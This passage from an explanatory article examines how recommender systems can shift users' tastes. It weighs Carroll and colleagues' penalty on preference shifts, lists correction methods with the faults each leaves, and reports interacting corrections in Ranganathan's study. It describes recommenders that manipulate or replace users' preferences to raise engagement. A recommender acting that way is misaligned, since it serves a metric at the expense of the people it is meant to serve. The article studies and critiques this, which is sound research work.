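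The improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising, because the recommender was trained on those scores. In a harder test, without access to the users' true tastes, the researchers trained a recommender on predicted users and tested it on the original simulated ones. It did almost as well. However, they had designed those users so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them. The method also requires assuming a rule for how tastes lead to choices. It still worked in the simulation when that rule was somewhat wrong, but with real people, boredom or a bad mood could easily look like a change in taste.

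A deeper objection is that someone must decide which changes are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues avoid a full answer by listing changes they trust and treating large departures from them as a reason to investigate. Ideally, they would compare users with people who had access to everything and time to consider it. They use random recommendations instead, but a random selection reflects any imbalance in the catalogue. If 80% of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, a user's "natural" tastes are the ones they would develop if about 80% of their recommendations were gossip.

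Comparing users with their original tastes has the opposite problem because it treats all learning as damage. Someone who came to love opera through recommendations would count as a failure. The original tastes may also come from an earlier recommender, as with the accounts that people on X had found through its algorithm.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders, and they don't want a system that tries to keep tastes fixed. Their best argument for the penalty is that leaving it out is also a judgement. A recommender that optimizes only engagement counts as successful even if it completely replaces someone's preferences, as long as that person keeps clicking. This is a good argument for some penalty, but it doesn't settle how large it should be or who should set it.

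Users could be asked whether a change in their tastes is welcome, but a successful manipulation could also change their answer. Asking them in advance avoids this, although nobody can foresee every taste they would be glad to acquire. How the change happens also matters. A listener who came to like opera after hearing it among many other things has a better claim to have chosen it than one whose feed stopped offering anything else. Carroll and colleagues' measure tracks the user's tastes and choices over time but not what else the user could have chosen, so it can't directly distinguish these two cases. It is therefore probably more useful as a warning before release than as an automatic penalty.

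### Faults that remain

| Correction | Faults it leaves untouched |
|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Clicks that users regret; items that never appear; preference drift |
| Exploration | Clicks that users regret; preference drift |
| Surveys | Items that users never saw; the views of people who don't answer |
| Delayed signals | Exposure bias; the incentive to make users easier to please |
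| User controls | Exposure bias; the experience of people who keep the default settings |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Distortion in the signals used to estimate tastes; harmful tastes that users already had |

None of these directly stops amplification. Even with a perfect estimate of users' preferences, retraining a generator only on chosen outputs would cause a 60% preference to dominate its outputs over time. Preventing this requires something like reference data, plural rewards, or limits on how hard the developer optimizes.

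The benefits of different corrections don't reliably add up when they are combined. Ranganathan and colleagues found that giving uncertain examples more weight in training raised engagement with releases less than a day old by 4.3%. When they added a correction for screen position, the gain shrank to a statistically insignificant 2%, and overall engagement on the homepage fell by 0.43%. Both corrections changed the scores and the data for the next round of training, so a company that wants to use several has to test them together.
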